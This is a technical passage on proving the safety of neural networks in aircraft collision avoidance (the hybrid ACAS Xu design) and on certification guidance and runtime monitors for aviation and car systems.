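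The 6% to 16% of boxes without a proof are probably spread unevenly. DeepPoly quickly proved the property where one piece of advice is clearly better than the others, and the exact verifiers were mostly needed where the system orders an avoidance manoeuvre. At distances above 10,000 feet, the tables advise "clear of conflict" in 95% of cases. The aircraft may therefore need the safety net more often in a close encounter than the overall percentages suggest.

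#### How much memory the design saves

Pagetti says that replacing the tables with networks reduces memory from 4 GB to 3 MB, whereas Damour and colleagues say the same networks take 150 MB. The smaller figure is easier to explain, because a network with five inputs, six layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs has about 13,300 weights and biases. At four bytes each, 45 such networks need 2.4 MB.

The hybrid design also has to store the unproved boxes. With fixed speeds, two opposite corners describe a box, which takes 24 bytes. Damour and colleagues need 974 kB for the Reluplex networks, or roughly 40,000 boxes. For two networks they trained themselves, they report only about 4 kB, which would be fewer than 200 boxes. Pagetti later reports between 18,000 and 32,000 unproved boxes for the retrained networks, so the 4 kB figure is a doubtful guide to what the method can usually achieve.

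Variable speeds increase the storage needed. Each box then takes 40 bytes, and the adversarial network leaves about 2.4 million boxes unproved, or 97 MB. A more compact format with one bit for every box, proved or not, would need only 4.6 MB. Either way, the table entries for the unproved boxes take up further space. The saving compared with 4 GB is still large, but smaller than with the networks alone, which would take 3 MB.

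#### What agreement with the tables guarantees

According to Damour and colleagues, the tables give a single piece of advice in 87% of the boxes. If the proof succeeds for such a box, the network and the tables agree exactly. The guarantee is weaker for the other boxes. If the advice is "strong left" at one corner and "strong right" at another, the network may output either anywhere in the box. This may matter, since MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* warns that choosing the wrong interpolation between table entries can result in collisions.

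Damour and colleagues criticise the ten properties in the Reluplex paper for having no explicit link to the avoidance standard, and consider them insufficient for certification. Comparison with the tables is more complete because it covers every situation in the chosen range, but any error in the tables becomes part of the specification.

Showing that a network agrees with the tables at each moment also does not establish how an encounter will end. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the early networks together with the motion of the aircraft and found the combination unsafe. They note that most earlier work had looked at the networks alone. The hybrid design should be less exposed to this problem, since it follows the tables wherever the network might depart from them. Damour and colleagues still planned simulations and reachability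 analysis of the complete system.

The best feature of this design is its response to a failed check. The system takes its advice from the tables in the same one-second cycle, and the aircraft still has a full set of manoeuvres available. An unnecessary switch uses some memory but does not reduce safety, because the tables' advice is at least as trustworthy as the network's. The verifier can therefore be incomplete, because each "unknown" only adds a box to the safety net. A car has no comparable table of correct answers for road images.

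### Verification during operation

Damour and colleagues finish all their proofs before the aircraft takes off. An aircraft could instead run a verifier in flight on a small region around the current situation. DeepPoly took 14 minutes for 304,000 boxes, or about 3 milliseconds per box, and ACAS Xu gives advice only once a second. Aircraft processors are slower than research computers, but there seems to be enough time for a fast verifier.

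It is harder to guarantee that the verifier always finishes in time. Pagetti lists a tight bound on worst-case execution time among the requirements for certified software. Interval arithmetic does the same amount of work for every region, so engineers can bound its time. Reluplex may have to split thousands of times on one region and hardly at all on the next. A practical system would therefore use fast, incomplete methods and treat a result of "unknown" as a warning.

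In the running example, suppose a sensor reads (0.8, 0) and each component may be wrong by up to 0.1. Interval arithmetic gives a and b in [0.6, 1.0], so y is in [1.2, 2.0] and the answer is "high" for any error in that range. If the error can be as large as 0.2, the answer is still always "high", as in the earlier robustness example, but the interval check fails and raises a false alarm.

A check of this kind needs no record of the training data, and engineers don't have to guess beforehand which inputs will matter. It proves that the sensor error can't change the answer, but not that the answer is right. A picture of an elephant may well be labeled a traffic sign, and keep that label despite any sensor error. The system also needs a fallback for when the check fails. If a person has time to review doubtful cases, the system can pass them on, and it can then use an estimate of the probability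 that each output is wrong instead of a proof. There isn't enough time for that review in a moving car or during an aircraft's close encounter.

*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) describes how to reuse most of the earlier verification work when the recorded set or the network changes. A warning may come from an unusual but legitimate image, which shows that the recorded set was too small. Engineers then have to enlarge the set and often retrain the network, and in principle either change invalidates the proof.

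Suppose the proof for the running network stored the slightly loose range y in [0.9, 1.8], and a new image extends the range of h1 from [0.7, 1.1] to [0.7, 1.2]. The new maximum of y is 1.7, which is inside the stored range. Anything already proved about later layers for all y in [0.9, 1.8] still holds, so the verifier can stop there.

The 2020 experiment used a one-tenth-scale vehicle that steers by camera. A verifier examined only the layers after the convolutions, because the available tools could not handle the complete network. It then checked four slightly adjusted versions of the original network. Each recheck took less than a tenth as long as the original verification. This makes it more realistic to respond to warnings by extending the proof, though doing so does not help the car at the moment it gives the warning.

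### What certification guidance asks for

In aviation, certification means evaluating an argument that a system complies with the regulations. *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE* (2024) explains that developers usually obtain certification by meeting a standard that expert committees have drafted and the authorities have recognised as an acceptable means of compliance. Existing software standards call for developers to trace each requirement to particular lines of code, but a trained network has no such lines because its behaviour comes from data.

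The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with guidelines that set objectives for developers. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (Werner, 2025) described these guidelines in January 2025 as still under development. Developers have to provide evidence that they have met each objective, which can include a proof.

A joint European and American working group, EUROCAE WG-114 and SAE G-34, has been drafting an industrial standard known as ED-324 or ARP6983. In Pagetti's 2023 outline of the process, developers first define the conditions in which the system will operate, then manage the data and design the model. Next, they combine verification of the model, which can include proofs, with "mitigation means", which are safeguards that act when the network fails. They later verify the model again as implemented on the actual hardware.

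The hybrid ACAS Xu design fits this scheme well. One claim in its safety argument is that developers should identify and mitigate the real situations in which the network is not robust. The proofs identify the boxes where the network may disagree with the tables, and the safety net takes over there. The proofs support only some of the 120 elements in the complete argument. Damour and colleagues also compare the network with the tables in simulation, in case the authorities do not accept agreement with the tables as sufficient. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) develops the argument further using the draft standard, but warns that parts of it might have to change with the final version.

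The separate step for the implemented model addresses some of the concerns about rounding. Pagetti's group generates C code from trained networks, and its outputs match those of the original software to within about one millionth. A proof carries over to the generated code if its margin is larger than the actual difference between the two outputs. The group also calculates the longest time the code can take to run.

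For perception networks, the guidance leads more directly to monitors. He and Schumann address EASA's objectives for a drone that follows a runway's centre line by camera. They combine a statistical analysis of the system with a monitoring architecture that can reduce risk during operation. In the hybrid ACAS Xu design, by contrast, a proof determines in advance when the backup takes over.

Requiring a monitor would achieve little without a way to evaluate it. Pagetti argues that a monitor should reject the inputs on which the network is wrong, whether or not they resemble the training data. Her group evaluates monitors by how much they improve the safety of the whole system and how much they reduce its ability to complete its mission. In tests on cars and drones, monitors designed to detect unfamiliar inputs were not always the best for safety. The group also objects to measures such as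 the AUROC, which average over all thresholds, because a deployed monitor uses only one.

This kind of evaluation requires deciding what happens after a warning. One of the group's examples is a drone that looks for a place to land in an emergency and aborts the flight if it finds none. If the monitor rejects a safe landing place, the drone may lose its only chance to land, so a false alarm can be as harmful as a missed error. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) point out that the aviation literature gives relatively little guidance on how such architectural choices affect safety and how easy it is to demonstrate.

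In the car industry, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) covers hazards that arise without any fault because the design can't cope with a situation, such as an image unlike anything in the training data. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Like the ACAS Xu developers, car makers have to find the situations in which the network fails, but they can't do it with tables, because they can't divide all road images into boxes and compare each with a known answer. A conditional proof like the one for the Audi network can cover some of these situations, and the monitor has to catch as many of the others as it can.
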